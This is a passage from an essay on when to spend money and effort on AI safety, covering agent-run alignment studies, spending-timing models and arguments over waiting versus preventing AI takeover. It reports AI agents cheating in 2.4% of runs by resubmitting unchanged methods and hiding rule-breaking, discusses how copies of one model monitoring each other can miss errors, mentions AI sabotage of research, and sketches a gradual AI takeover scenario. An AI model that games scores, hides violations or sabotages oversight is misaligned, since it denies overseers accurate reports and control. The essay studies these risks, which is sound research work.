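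The agents made progress on all ten. Their best methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as the ones the agents had used. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. On all seven problems for which people submitted ideas, the agents' best method outperformed the best human one, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to outperform it. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a person $150.

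The comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. People had to submit ideas they couldn't test and improve, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. On three of the seven problems, no human idea that left the model's other abilities intact scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat. But agents also did no better when they started from a human idea, so experienced researchers may already have little to add to the search for methods on problems of this sort.

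The agents did much worse on open-ended research. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave an agent six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing for experiments, to answer each one. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but the researchers firmly rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

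The agents mostly made errors of judgement. They chose sensible directions, then gave up on them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. They finished after spending less than half their budget, even though their papers had never passed their own reviews. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same faults appeared.

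Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Companies have also released more capable models since. But both studies relied mainly on the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a difference in ability can't explain why one went well and the other badly. The tasks differed in that the agents in Chen's study got a score after each attempt, which showed whether they were getting closer, while those in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer.

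A large part of alignment work is reducing known faults that a test can measure, and AI may soon make that part cheap. Working out whether a system much more capable than people has hidden aims is more open-ended, because nobody has a test that settles it.

### Checking the work

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers a plan in which each generation of AI helps to align the next, and describes three ways it could fail. An AI might sabotage the research, or the AI and human researchers might fail to find a solution and know it. The paper is about the third, in which the research looks convincing but contains errors that neither people nor AIs notice, leaving everyone confident that the next system is safe.

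Suppose AI researchers produce 1,000 results, of which 50 contain a serious error, and reviewers catch 40 of those. About 1% of the results that pass are wrong. If the case for a system's safety depends on 20 of them, and the errors are independent, there is about an 18% chance that at least one is mistaken. If the reviewers are copies of the AI that did the research, the errors probably aren't independent, because a copy is likely to find the same bad argument convincing. The reviewers might then miss nearly all 50.

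In the study by Chen and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 was both the researcher and the monitor that approved the researcher's code. The monitoring found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get another chance at a higher score, and others hid that they had broken a rule. The 2.4% includes only detected cheating, on tasks chosen partly because they are easy to check. Trammell raises a similar concern about AI research teams in general. Copies of one model share its biases, so a hundred copies of Einstein might have made slower progress in quantum mechanics than Einstein and Bohr did by disagreeing. He expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied.

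People could check the work, but then the number of qualified people would limit how fast the research could progress. An AI company that produced a thousand alignment papers in a week would need experts to read them, and it takes years to train an expert. Money spent training alignment researchers today could therefore become more valuable once AI does most of the research.

### If AI speeds up everything

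AI that speeds up alignment research will probably speed up other AI research too, which brings the danger closer. Suppose the lead time would normally be 12 years and the response would take 11, with 2 for recognition, 1 for funding, 6 for research and 2 for deployment. If AI makes all technical research three times as fast from the day of the warning, the research takes 2 years, but the lead time shrinks to 4. Recognition, funding and deployment still take 5 years, so the response takes 7 years and finishes 3 years too late.

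In that example, equal acceleration turns a success into a failure because committees and budgets don't speed up when research does. But the acceleration might not be equal, because a developer can direct its AI researchers towards alignment, or stop training more capable systems while alignment research catches up. Alignment research would be an excellent use of such a pause, since a few weeks of automated work could equal years of human work. It is doubtful that developers would take these steps, given that OpenAI reportedly didn't keep its promise to give alignment a fifth of its computing power.

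But automation could also help developers build more capable systems before it helps anyone judge whether those systems are safe. The two studies suggest that AI researchers are most useful when they can measure success, and it is usually easy to measure whether a model has become faster or better at programming.

Early researchers can help with this by making more of alignment measurable. People had spent years developing the tests for deception and other faults that the agents in the Anthropic study relied on. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise for a single test, the improvements didn't carry over to others, so a broad set of good tests mattered. So even someone who expects AI to do most alignment research later has a reason to fund such tests now, along with ways to check work that no existing test can score.

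## Calculating when to spend

A donor who accepts that early research is useful may still wonder whether to spend her money this year or keep it until people know more. Economists have a precise argument for keeping it. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that if someone can't undo a decision and expects to learn something relevant later, leaving the decision open has value in itself, called option value.

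### Waiting for information

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a threat is real. If it is real and nobody acts, it will do $100 billion of damage. A $15 billion programme would prevent all the damage, but the government can't get the money back if the threat turns out to be imaginary. Scientists will know for certain whether the threat is real in five years, before any damage would occur.

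If the government never acts, it loses $20 billion on average, so paying $15 billion now is better than doing nothing. But if it waits for the scientists, it pays only in the 20% of cases where the threat is real, which costs $3 billion on average. The option to wait is therefore worth $12 billion.

Suppose instead that the damage comes before the scientists finish and nobody can repair it. Waiting then has the same result as never acting, an average loss of $20 billion, and the government does better by paying at once.

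In practice, nobody knows which will come first. If *q* is the chance that a real threat strikes before the scientists finish, the average cost of waiting, in billions of dollars, is

0.2 × (100*q* + 15(1 − *q*)) = 3 + 17*q*.

This is less than 15 as long as *q* is below about 71%, so waiting can be sensible even when the answer will probably come too late. But if the damage is $10 trillion, the cost of waiting becomes 3 + 1,997*q*, and a chance of about 0.6% of being too late justifies acting now.

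The example assumes that information arrives for free. In reality somebody has to pay the scientists, and a government that wants to wait for their answer has no reason to delay funding the research.

The case for waiting also depends on which decision people can't undo. In Arrow and Fisher's example, that decision was building on wild land, and waiting preserved the land. With AI, donors can absorb the loss of a wasted research grant, but releasing a system that people can't control may be permanent. Option value can therefore be a reason to delay the release as well as the spending.

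### Ord's reasons for working early or late

The government in the example could buy the same programme now or later, but real programmes usually improve as people learn more about a danger. Toby Ord, whose risk estimates Shulman and Thornley used, argued in a 2014 analysis for the Global Priorities Project that the further off a threat is, the less people know about its form, how likely it is, and what would help against it.

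He imagines someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She might later learn that AI was not the main danger, or that she had worked on an unimportant part of it. Ordinary AI researchers might have done the same work anyway, or regulation might have mattered more. In any of these cases, she would have wasted less effort by waiting.

Four other effects favour early work. The first, which Ord calls course setting, is that people working on the wrong thing waste less effort the sooner they find out. The second is self-improvement, such as training, which is worth more to somebody with many years left to use it. The third is growth, because invested money earns returns and new recruits bring in others. Ord thought an hour of early recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of work later. The fourth is that research with many steps that must be done in order needs an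 early start. He was least certain about this effect, since the examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most.

Ord concluded that people should begin with direction, skills and growth, and do most of the research on specific risks in later decades. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done immediately had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. Money and political influence are least affected by the difficulty of seeing ahead, because people can use them for whatever turns out to matter. He allowed for some early research if it showed whether a risk was credible, gave the subject academic standing, or helped with recruiting.

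This advice depended on having a lot of time. Ord relied on a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and leading AI researchers by 2050, so he expected most of the risk to be 25 to 35 years away. A movement that grows by 10% a year is about 17 times as large after 30 years but only 1.6 times as large after five. If AI comes in five years, there is little time for growth to make up for the research that people put off. (Ord also expected growth to level off once a movement had reached the people who were easiest to interest.)

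In 2026 a curator at the Effective Altruism Forum drew attention to the post again and asked whether people had divided their resources correctly in the years since, or should have put more into funding, power, general expertise, and the size and cohesion of their community. Three readers left short replies. One thought the movement still had less talent and power than big problems require, and that people had several times drained resources from projects that were growing well. Another wished the movement had invested in growth like the School for Moral Ambition, an organisation that encourages people to take up more useful careers. The third said that people who expect AI soon have more influence on the discussion than they deserve.

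Three comments aren't enough to settle whether Ord was right, and the history of the field gives mixed evidence. Coefficient Giving's shortage of people to fund suggests more recruiting and training in 2014 would have been useful, and MIRI's failed research programme looks like a case of nearsightedness. But only three years after Ord's post, Christiano and his colleagues ran successful experiments with human feedback, the sort of specific research he would mostly have left for later.

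### Preparing for early or late AI

Ord described which way each effect pushes, but not how to weigh them against each other. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, tried to weigh them for one decision. He compared extra safety work aimed at human-level AI arriving within 20 years with extra work aimed at it arriving in 20 to 70 years. Early AI seemed much less likely, but only people working at the time could prepare for it, whereas many others would have a chance to prepare for late AI.

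In both cases,

value of extra work = chance of facing the problem × chance that the extra work solves it.

To estimate the second part, Cotton-Barratt assumes that nobody has much idea how hard the problem is. For example, the work it needs might be equally likely to fall in each of five ranges, from 10 to 100 researcher-years, from 100 to 1,000, and so on up to a million. Each tenfold increase in work then adds 20 percentage points to the chance of success. Going from 100 researcher-years to 1,000 takes 900 more, and the next 20 points take another 9,000, so each extra researcher-year does about a tenth as much good once people have done ten times as much work. In general, the value of one more unit of work is proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is the total work the problem will receive before people need the solution.

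He then multiplies this by *n*, the relevance of work done now, to allow for nearsightedness. If *p* is the probability of each case, the value of work for early AI divided by the value of work for late AI is

p(early)/p(late) × n(early)/n(late) × r(late)/r(early).

This model assumes that extra work now has no effect on how much others do later. His second model assumes the opposite extreme, that work on each problem grows exponentially and attracts more work in proportion. Adding 1% to the total now then leaves it 1% larger at every later date. By the reasoning above, an extra 1% adds the same amount to the chance of success whenever people need the solution. A unit of work is therefore most useful where people have done least so far, because it adds the largest percentage there. If *h* is the work done up to now, the ratio becomes

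p(early)/p(late) × h(late)/h(early).

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Eight people estimated the probabilities after a discussion. He also collected five estimates of each of the other factors, made without discussion.

| Factor | Meaning | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(early)/p(late) | How likely early AI is, compared with late AI | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
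| n(early)/n(late) | How relevant today's work is to early AI, compared with late AI | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| r(late)/r(early) | How many times more work late AI will receive in total | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
| h(late)/h(early) | How many times more work late AI has received so far | 3 | 1 to 10 |

With the medians, the first model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so work for early AI is about three times as valuable as work for late AI. The second gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work for late AI is about one and a half times as valuable. He designed the models to err in opposite directions and thought the true value was probably between the two results. He tentatively concluded that people should pay more attention to early AI, and that work for late AI is useful mainly for attracting more work.

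The estimates varied so much that they could support almost any answer. The first model gives 0.12 with the lowest estimate for every factor and 153 with the highest. The result also depends on the assumption about returns, as Cotton-Barratt acknowledges. If the value of an extra unit falls with the square root of the total instead of with the total itself, the factor of 10 becomes 3.2 and the first model gives 1.04, so neither kind of work is clearly better.

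The probabilities would be quite different today. In his March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2038 and an 80% chance of arriving between 3 and 100 years from now. He defines this as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific progress, which is probably a stricter definition than the one in the 2015 models.

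Our recalculation starts Cotton-Barratt's two periods from 2026, so that early AI means AI by 2046 and late AI means AI between 2046 and 2096. On Ord's forecast, early AI has at least a 50% chance and late AI less than 40%, so the ratio of the early probability to the late one is at least 0.5 ÷ 0.4, or 1.25, instead of 0.22. If nothing else changes, the first model gives at least 19 and the second at least 3.75, so both now favour work for early AI.

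But the other factors have probably changed too. The first model is robust, because even at 1.25 it favours late AI only if late AI will receive less than about half as much work as early AI. The second model is less robust. Much recent work assumes that AI will come soon, and if people have already done three times as much work for early AI as for late AI, the second model gives 1.25 ÷ 3, or 0.42, and favours late AI again.

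### A spending plan for one funder

Cotton-Barratt's models are for deciding what to do with one more unit of work. A foundation also has to decide how much of its money to spend each year. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a model for this in which one funder controls all the money for reducing the risk from AI. Each year the funder can spend on research, spend on influence over AI developers, or save. The funder's money, research and influence are stocks that change over time. With the default values for the period before any alarm, the equations are

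change in money = investment returns − spending on research − spending on influence

change in research = (spending on research)^0.3 − 3% of existing research

change in influence = *c* × (spending on influence)^0.2 × (existing influence)^0.3 − 25% of existing influence.

The exponents of 0.3 and 0.2 represent diminishing returns to spending, much as λ did for the number of researchers. Doubling a year's spending on research produces about 23% more new research. Research goes out of date slowly, but influence fades much faster, with a half-life of under three years, for instance because the developers who listen to the funder may fall behind others. The factor *c* falls as more groups compete for influence, until a dollar buys a fiftieth of what it bought in 2015.

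Research and influence together make up preparedness, *S*, and each can partly replace the other. If AGI arrives, the chance that it goes well is

1 / (1 + e^(−*l*(*S* − *S*₀))),

where *S*₀ is the preparedness that gives even odds and *l* sets how steep the curve is. The curve is S-shaped. If *l* is 1 and *S*₀ is 5, going from 0 to 1 unit of preparedness raises the chance of success by about one percentage point, and going from 4 to 5 raises it by 23. Above 9 units, another unit again adds only about one point. The funder looks for the spending plan that gives the highest chance of success, averaged over the possible dates of AGI. The model also discounts later success by 2% a year, because another disaster could make the work useless before then.

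Cook and Corlouer found these average rates for 2022 to 2030, as a share of the funder's capital:

| Difficulty of success | AGI expected around 2030 | Around 2040 | Around 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% a year | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% to 6.5% |

They estimated that funders were spending at most 3% a year. The S-shape helps explain why hard problems call for the fastest spending when AGI is close and the slowest when it is far away. A funder with little time has to spend quickly to reach the steep part of the curve, while one with decades can let the money grow first, because a little extra preparedness at the flat bottom does hardly any good.

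How much the plan matters also depends on the case. With medium difficulty and AGI around 2030, the best plan raised the discounted chance of success by 39% relative to spending 4% of capital every year. In the hard case with AGI around 2050, it raised the chance by less than 2%. In a later version that allowed for uncertainty about most of the inputs, the best fixed rate was only 4% to 6% a year. If the rate could change in 2030, the best rates were about 8% before then and 6% after. A funder who is unsure about the inputs therefore has a reason to spend faster than funders did in 2022, but not to spend a third of her capital every year.

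### What a fire alarm would change

The main results assume that nobody will know when AGI is about to arrive. Cook and Corlouer also added a "fire alarm", a moment when the funder learns the date and can spend some of the remaining money. The discounted chance of success rose by 36% in relative terms with six months' notice and a tenth of the remaining money available to spend, and by 56% with a year's notice and a fifth available.

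Expecting an alarm also made it best to spend more beforehand rather than save for the emergency, probably because money buys little research after the alarm. The exponent on research spending is then only 0.05, so doubling it produces less than 4% more new research. Cook and Corlouer expected that only a few people, perhaps inside one company, would have the access to do useful work. Existing research makes those people more productive, but the funder has to pay for it before the alarm.

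This result is shaky, however. In the later version, they said that leaving out the spending after an alarm would probably raise the recommended rate, which is the opposite of what this result suggests. A commenter also found that the comparison between money spent before and after the alarm depends on the unit of currency. Spending of $100 million a year, measured in millions, gives 100^0.3, or about 4, before the alarm and 100^0.05, or about 1.3, afterwards. Measured in billions, it gives about 0.5 before and 0.9 afterwards, so spending after the alarm looks more productive. Cook replied that the main results had no alarm and that he thought his choice of millions avoided the reversal, which defends the main results better than the finding about alarms.

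### Limits of the spending model

Cook and Corlouer thought their model's biggest omission was research paid for by others. If universities and companies will solve the problem anyway, the funder's timing hardly matters. The model also leaves out any help that AI gives to safety research and any effect of spending on when AGI arrives, although influence might help slow it down. Returns to spending follow the same formula every year, though a field with more experienced grantmakers and more organisations can use money better. The model has around 40 adjustable inputs. Cook supplied the default values and said he had thought about each for at least five minutes, and about some for only five.

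Funding is also less reliable in reality than in the main model. The post came out on 24 October 2022 and counted about $32 billion of wealth in the effective altruism movement, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of FTX. FTX went bankrupt 18 days later. The main model doesn't include sudden losses like this, or equally sudden gains from a large new donor, though the later version does allow the funder's capital to fall.

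The same commenter objected to modelling a single funder. When several donors control the budget, each has to consider how the others will respond, and the mathematics quickly becomes too difficult. For example, if the best rate for the whole field is 10% a year and donors with half the money already spend 18% of theirs, the others would bring the total to 10% by spending only 2%. Cook thought one funder was a reasonable approximation because the donors share a goal. The approximation had some basis when one foundation supplied most of the grants, but it will become less realistic if many new donors arrive.

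Other readers doubted that people could spend so much money well. One suggested that funders might already be paying for every project that seemed worthwhile, or that much faster spending would give the movement a reputation for extravagance. In the model, another dollar always buys at least a little more research. If good projects run out, the recommended rates are too high until someone creates new ones.

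### Whether success is worth more on one date than another

All of the models so far treat success as equally valuable whenever AI arrives. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) drops this assumption. The note compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It defines leverage as how much good an action does if a given scenario comes true, and leaves aside how likely the scenario is. For somebody trying to prevent AI from taking over,

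leverage = reduction in the risk of takeover × value of the future if there is no takeover.

Two people estimated the second factor by multiplying the chances that humanity avoids other disasters, such as a handful of people seizing control of the world. Both thought the future would be worth most if AI came around 2035. They thought a sudden arrival in 2027 would make an extreme concentration of power more likely, and that by 2045 China would be more likely to lead, which they considered worse for the values that shape the future. One estimated that avoiding takeover would be worth 29% more in 2035 than in 2027, and the other estimated 54% more. If the two scenarios are equally likely, a researcher should then concentrate on the 2027 scenario only if she could reduce the risk by at least that much more there than in the 2035 one.

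Forethought concludes that experienced researchers who can start at once probably meet that condition, but donors probably don't. If AI comes within two years, there won't be time to train people and set up organisations, so there would be few good uses for tens of billions of dollars. By 2035 there may be many more organisations to fund, and donors may be able to pay for thousands of AIs to do research under human control. For people who want to improve the future in other ways, the note tentatively recommends focusing on even later dates, because humanity is then more likely to have avoided a takeover.

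The distinction between money and labour is probably more reliable than the estimates. The two people who made the estimates admit that, on another day, they could easily have found that success was worth most on short timelines. All three of their scenarios fall within 20 years of 2026, so they would count as early AI in Cotton-Barratt's terms, which shows how far expectations have moved.

### Planning for a wide range of dates

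Planning for only one scenario would be a mistake. Ord argues in the 2026 essay that people should hold broad timelines for AI rather than short or long ones, because well-informed experts disagree and many are very uncertain themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, known for expecting AI soon, gives 2030 as his median date for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but his 80% range runs from 2027 to after 2050. On his forecast, such AI has a 28% chance of arriving during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next, and 37% later.

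Ord rejects waiting for this uncertainty to go away, because he expects it to last until the events are upon us, when only the bluntest measures would still be possible. In terms of the opening example, he thinks *q* is high. He recommends that governments and universities do more to prepare for AI that comes soon.

For people who already work on the problem, his advice is closer to what he wrote in 2014. He suspects they may be doing too little work that takes five years or more to produce results, such as founding a research field or training students. He thinks a book needs about five years from the first plan to real influence, and that there is about a one in five chance of transformative AI coming sooner. The book therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would have without a deadline.

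The same method works for slower projects. If Ord's probability rises evenly from 20% after five years to 50% after twelve, an eight-year project has about a one in three chance of finishing after AI arrives. The project is still better than an immediate alternative if it would do more than one and a half times as much good. However, Ord expects more people to work on AI safety later, which makes direct work more valuable now. He thinks this can matter more than the risk of finishing too late. When someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, he guesses that it remains the best about half the time after accounting for these factors.

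### Bostrom on safety research before and after AGI

A donor's timing also depends on when safety research goes fastest. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, treats this as part of a different problem, when to launch a superintelligent system. He considers only the interests of people already alive. They will all die eventually without the system, and if it goes well it might cure ageing. He assumes that a successful launch would raise their average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400. If the only choice were to launch at once or never, launching would then increase their life expectancy unless the risk of killing everyone was above about 97%.

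The answer changes if safety research lowers the risk while people wait. Let *p*₀ be the initial risk and *r* the rate at which research reduces it. Let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be people's yearly risk of dying before and after a successful launch, which are 1/40 and 1/1,400. The best time to wait is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if this comes out negative. With an initial risk of 50%, the formula gives these results:

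| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

The longest waits come with moderate progress, because very slow progress isn't worth waiting for and very fast progress soon makes further waiting unnecessary. A 19% risk of killing everyone is acceptable here only because the calculation excludes future generations. Bostrom leaves them for later work, and including them would favour much more patience, as he argued in earlier papers.

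Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves at a steady rate. Until somebody builds AGI, researchers can study only weaker systems and general theories, so he assumes moderate progress. After developers build AGI but before they release it widely, they can test the system itself and use it to help with the research. Bostrom calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall". Progress is very rapid for weeks or months and still fast for about a year after that. It then returns to roughly its earlier rate for several years, and finally becomes very slow as the remaining problems get harder.

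With this pattern, the best plan is often to pause for some months or a few years after AGI becomes possible. In many cases, it is also best to reach that point sooner than people otherwise would, so that the fast research can begin. His slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

An example with invented rates shows how much depends on the windfall. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% of its current level each year for the five years before AGI, leaving a risk of 30%. Developers then pause for 15 months, and the risk falls at a yearly rate of 90% for the first three months and 50% for the rest, ending at about 8%. If research had continued at the old rate during the pause, the risk would still be 26%. The risk falls more during the 15-month pause than in the previous five years because of the rates the example assumes.

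Bostrom's rates are also assumptions, and he chose different ones for different scenarios. They don't depend on what happened earlier, so in his model the windfall is the same size whether or not researchers spent the years before AGI building tests and training colleagues. If the windfall does depend on such preparation, hurrying to AGI would make it smaller.

In another version of the model, developers repeatedly test the system during the pause and launch it sooner if it passes. Here too, waiting has option value because nobody can undo the launch. Bostrom stresses that testing helps only if the people in charge let the results affect their decision. He also notes that the leading company is ahead by a few months at most, so it can't pause alone for long before rivals catch up. The pauses of 2026 lasted from days to weeks, which would be long enough to gain only part of the windfall at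 best.

### The assumptions that decide the answer

| Assumption | When it favours earlier spending | Where the models get it |
|---|---|---|
| Date of AI | If AI is likely to come soon | Forecasts and personal estimates |
| Relevance of early work | If most of it will still be useful | Guesses |
| Returns to more work at once | If they fall steeply | Formulas chosen in advance |
| Work by others later | If they will do a lot of it | Guesses in Cotton-Barratt; mostly absent from Cook and Corlouer |
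| Effect of early work on later work | If it attracts people or makes them more productive | None or very strong in Cotton-Barratt; none on the windfall in Bostrom |
| Usefulness of money near the end | If late money buys little research | A guess in Cook and Corlouer; absent from Bostrom |

Modellers set nearly all of these inputs by hand, but their models can help show which assumptions matter. Cotton-Barratt's first formula still favours work on early AI after large changes in its inputs, while the second formula's result can reverse if people have already shifted their work towards early AI. A precise spending rate, such as 12% of capital a year, deserves much less trust because it depends on dozens of guesses and on equations that may not describe the problem well.

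The widest disagreement is about the last months before powerful AI. Bostrom assumes that safety research will go faster than ever in those months, whereas Cook and Corlouer assume that extra money for research will achieve almost nothing. Both could be right if a few people with access to the new system learn a great deal in a short time, but a donor outside the company cannot help them. In that case, the donor should spend earlier, on the people, tests and methods they will need.

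Forethought expects money to be more useful if it is spent later, because it could then pay for AI agents to do research. If these agents become as good at open-ended research as they are at problems with a clear test, and companies let outsiders use them for it, donors have a good reason to save some money. But somebody would still have to arrange that access beforehand.

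## Relying on adaptation after harm appears

All the models of when to spend assume that people have to prevent the catastrophe. A donor could keep most of her money if people could correct mistakes after harm appeared, but that works only for certain kinds of mistake.

### What trial and error needs

People can learn from a mistake if they survive it, notice it and trace it to its cause. They must also correct mistakes at least as fast as new ones occur.

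Civil aviation meets these conditions. In 1954 two de Havilland Comets, the first type of jet airliner, broke up over the Mediterranean within three months of each other, killing all 56 people aboard. The airlines and their engineers survived, and the harm was obvious, but the cause was hard to find. After the first crash, engineers fixed everything they could think of and the Comets returned to service, but then the second one broke up. Investigators then put a whole fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside it to simulate flights, until the metal split from fatigue. Redesigned Comets carried passengers again in 1958, and other manufacturers applied the findings to their own aircraft. After decades of such corrections, flying had become so safe that no passenger jet crashed fatally anywhere in 2017.

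Even in aviation, people sometimes correct a fault too slowly. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after software that relied on one faulty sensor kept pushing its nose down. Boeing and the American regulator soon suspected the software, but they let the other aircraft keep flying, with a warning to pilots, while Boeing worked on a repair. Less than five months later a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, bringing the deaths from the two crashes to 346. The American regulator then grounded the MAX for 20 months, which was possible because airlines had other planes to fly.

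Speed could be a bigger problem with AI. Suppose a technology produces 10 new kinds of fault a year and engineers can fix 12, so they keep up. If development then accelerates until 20 appear each year and engineers can fix only 15, they will have a backlog of 25 after five years, even though they are working faster than before.

An event that leaves no survivors fails the first condition, so the others don't matter. Imagine a technology with a 2% yearly risk of a serious accident, and a society that halves the risk after each one. If people can survive the accidents, the risk falls to 1% after the first, 0.5% after the second, and so on. If the first accident kills everyone, the society never gets to reduce the risk. It stays at 2% a year for as long as anyone is alive, and the chance of lasting a century is about 13%.

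People can also learn from near misses, as airlines do when pilots report them. For an existential risk, near misses and smaller failures of the same kind are the only experience people can learn from. Whether that is enough for AI depends on how closely the failures of weak systems resemble those of strong ones.

### Resilience, and technologies that are hard to change

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the general case for learning by experience in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, which means coping with and recovering from dangers nobody predicted. He usually preferred resilience, because wealth and general knowledge help against almost any danger. People who try to prevent every imaginable harm spend money on dangers that will never appear, and they lose the safety that new technology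 brings. For example, banning the first vaccines because they sometimes made people ill would have caused far more deaths than it prevented.

Wildavsky conceded that anticipation works better when people can predict a danger and know what to do about it. AI misalignment doesn't meet either condition very well, so by his criteria resilience seems the better strategy. But he also described trial and error as a way of accepting small dangers to avoid large ones, which doesn't help if a single trial could cause a large one.

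David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know enough about its effects to see why they should. By the time they know, industries have grown up around it and change is slow and expensive. One of his cases was lead in petrol. Oil companies began adding it in the 1920s to stop engines from knocking, and car makers later designed engines that needed it. The last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped in 2021.

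Because Collingridge didn't think better forecasts would solve this, he advised people to prefer technologies whose faults show up quickly and to keep them easy to change. That takes effort at the start, so even people who trust later correction have a reason to do some work early. With AI, it might mean that hospitals and ministries keep enough trained staff to carry on if they have to switch a model off.

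In a 2002 paper, Bostrom rejected the reactive approach to existential risks because nobody would be left to learn from the disaster. He also argued that people's institutions, moral norms and attitudes to danger may serve them badly against a kind of disaster they have never experienced, because these developed through disasters that people survived. He concluded that people would need foresight and a willingness to pay for prevention before anything had gone wrong.

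Wildavsky and Bostrom could both be right, about different hazards. Much of the argument about waiting is over which sort of hazard AI is.

### Hanson's case for waiting

Robin Hanson thinks AI is probably like cars and aeroplanes, and has argued since 2017 that people should mostly deal with its problems as they come up. His argument starts with organisations such as firms, cities and nations, which people keep largely under control even though they are far more powerful than any individual and, in his view, smarter. Victims sue a firm that harms them, customers go elsewhere, and governments leave rogue states out of their alliances. People seldom control an organisation by approving its decisions in advance or studying its motives.

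His essay *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022) applies this to a world in which many companies sell AI systems of similar ability. If a taxi firm's scheduling system stopped sending cars to passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI that ran a company or an army could do more damage before its owners cut off its supplies. But human managers and generals can also stop obeying the people they work for, and societies have long experience with coups. One firm's loss of control seldom threatens other firms. Where bystanders could get hurt, as they can with cars and planes, Hanson thinks liability insurance is enough.

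He also expects people to know more later. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, he asks readers to imagine giving people in the year 1000 the job of preparing for nuclear war or social media addiction. They could not have done anything useful. Engineers do look for failures that have never happened, for instance in nuclear power stations, but they need a concrete design to work from. Most technologies also fail on a small scale first. Car crashes are frequent and local, so people could wait until they saw some before deciding what to do. Money not spent on early analysis can also grow and pay for more analysis later.

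Hanson makes an exception for what he and Yudkowsky call "foom". In this scenario, a small team finds one big improvement to its AI, which lets the AI find others, and within hours to months the system is more powerful than the rest of the world put together. Lawsuits and competitors would be useless against it, so people would have to make it safe beforehand. Hanson stresses that foom requires one small part of the world to far outgrow the rest, not just very intelligent machines or even very fast growth across the whole economy.

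He thinks this is possible but unlikely, because innovation is rarely so "lumpy". Most progress comes from many small improvements. The world's best locomotive got faster and more efficient in steps, but the largest steps made up only a small part of the total gain. Similarly, the most-cited papers in every academic field get a fairly small fraction of all citations. He says he would change his mind if, for example, a study showed that a better basic design makes an AI system a hundred times as good, rather than 10% better.

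Hanson told AI Impacts that some people should always be asking whether it is time to act, and that between ten and a hundred were probably enough. He worried that a large movement would raise false alarms for so long that nobody would believe it when the danger was real. He proposed instead a tracking system that would show when to start.

This part of the case has held up least well. Hanson said in 2019 that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and that nobody should build a research field until shortly before they need it. If Ord's forecast of an even chance by 2038 is roughly right, then by Hanson's reasoning it is already time to start building a field that takes ten years to build.

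Insurance fails for the largest harms for the same reasons liability does. It works for cars because each crash is small.

### Takeover without a sudden leap

Several critics think Hanson is wrong to make so much depend on foom. One, who wrote the forecast *What 2026 Looks Like*, replied to him in the discussion under *Linkpost*, which shared the 2022 essay. In the critic's scenario, AI systems gain power slowly at first and more quickly once they speed up research. A group of them eventually controls the world's future, some time before the fastest growth begins, without any single system overtaking the world.

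The critic disputed the argument that rival AIs would hold each other in check, saying that rivals often cooperate against a weaker party. European colonial powers fought one another while conquering the same peoples. As AIs become more capable, humans will contribute less to whichever side they join, until no AI gains anything by protecting them.

The reply, apparently from Hanson, accepted that AIs could become powerful but did not accept that they would form a coalition against people. Horses lost out to humans, but they never built humans or gave each one a job in a society that horses ran.

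The critic then imagined an island called Atlantis, which European traders reach in 1500. High cliffs protect it from invasion, so the Europeans can enter only as servants, craftsmen and merchants, on Atlantean terms. Atlanteans may use European tools, but the law forbids them to understand European ideas, which represents people's inability to keep up with advanced AI. Trade makes everyone richer, and the Europeans multiply. By 1800 they outnumber the Atlanteans by a hundred to one and run nearly the whole economy. The critic thinks the Atlanteans shouldn't expect to stay in charge merely because the change was gradual and the newcomers began as employees.

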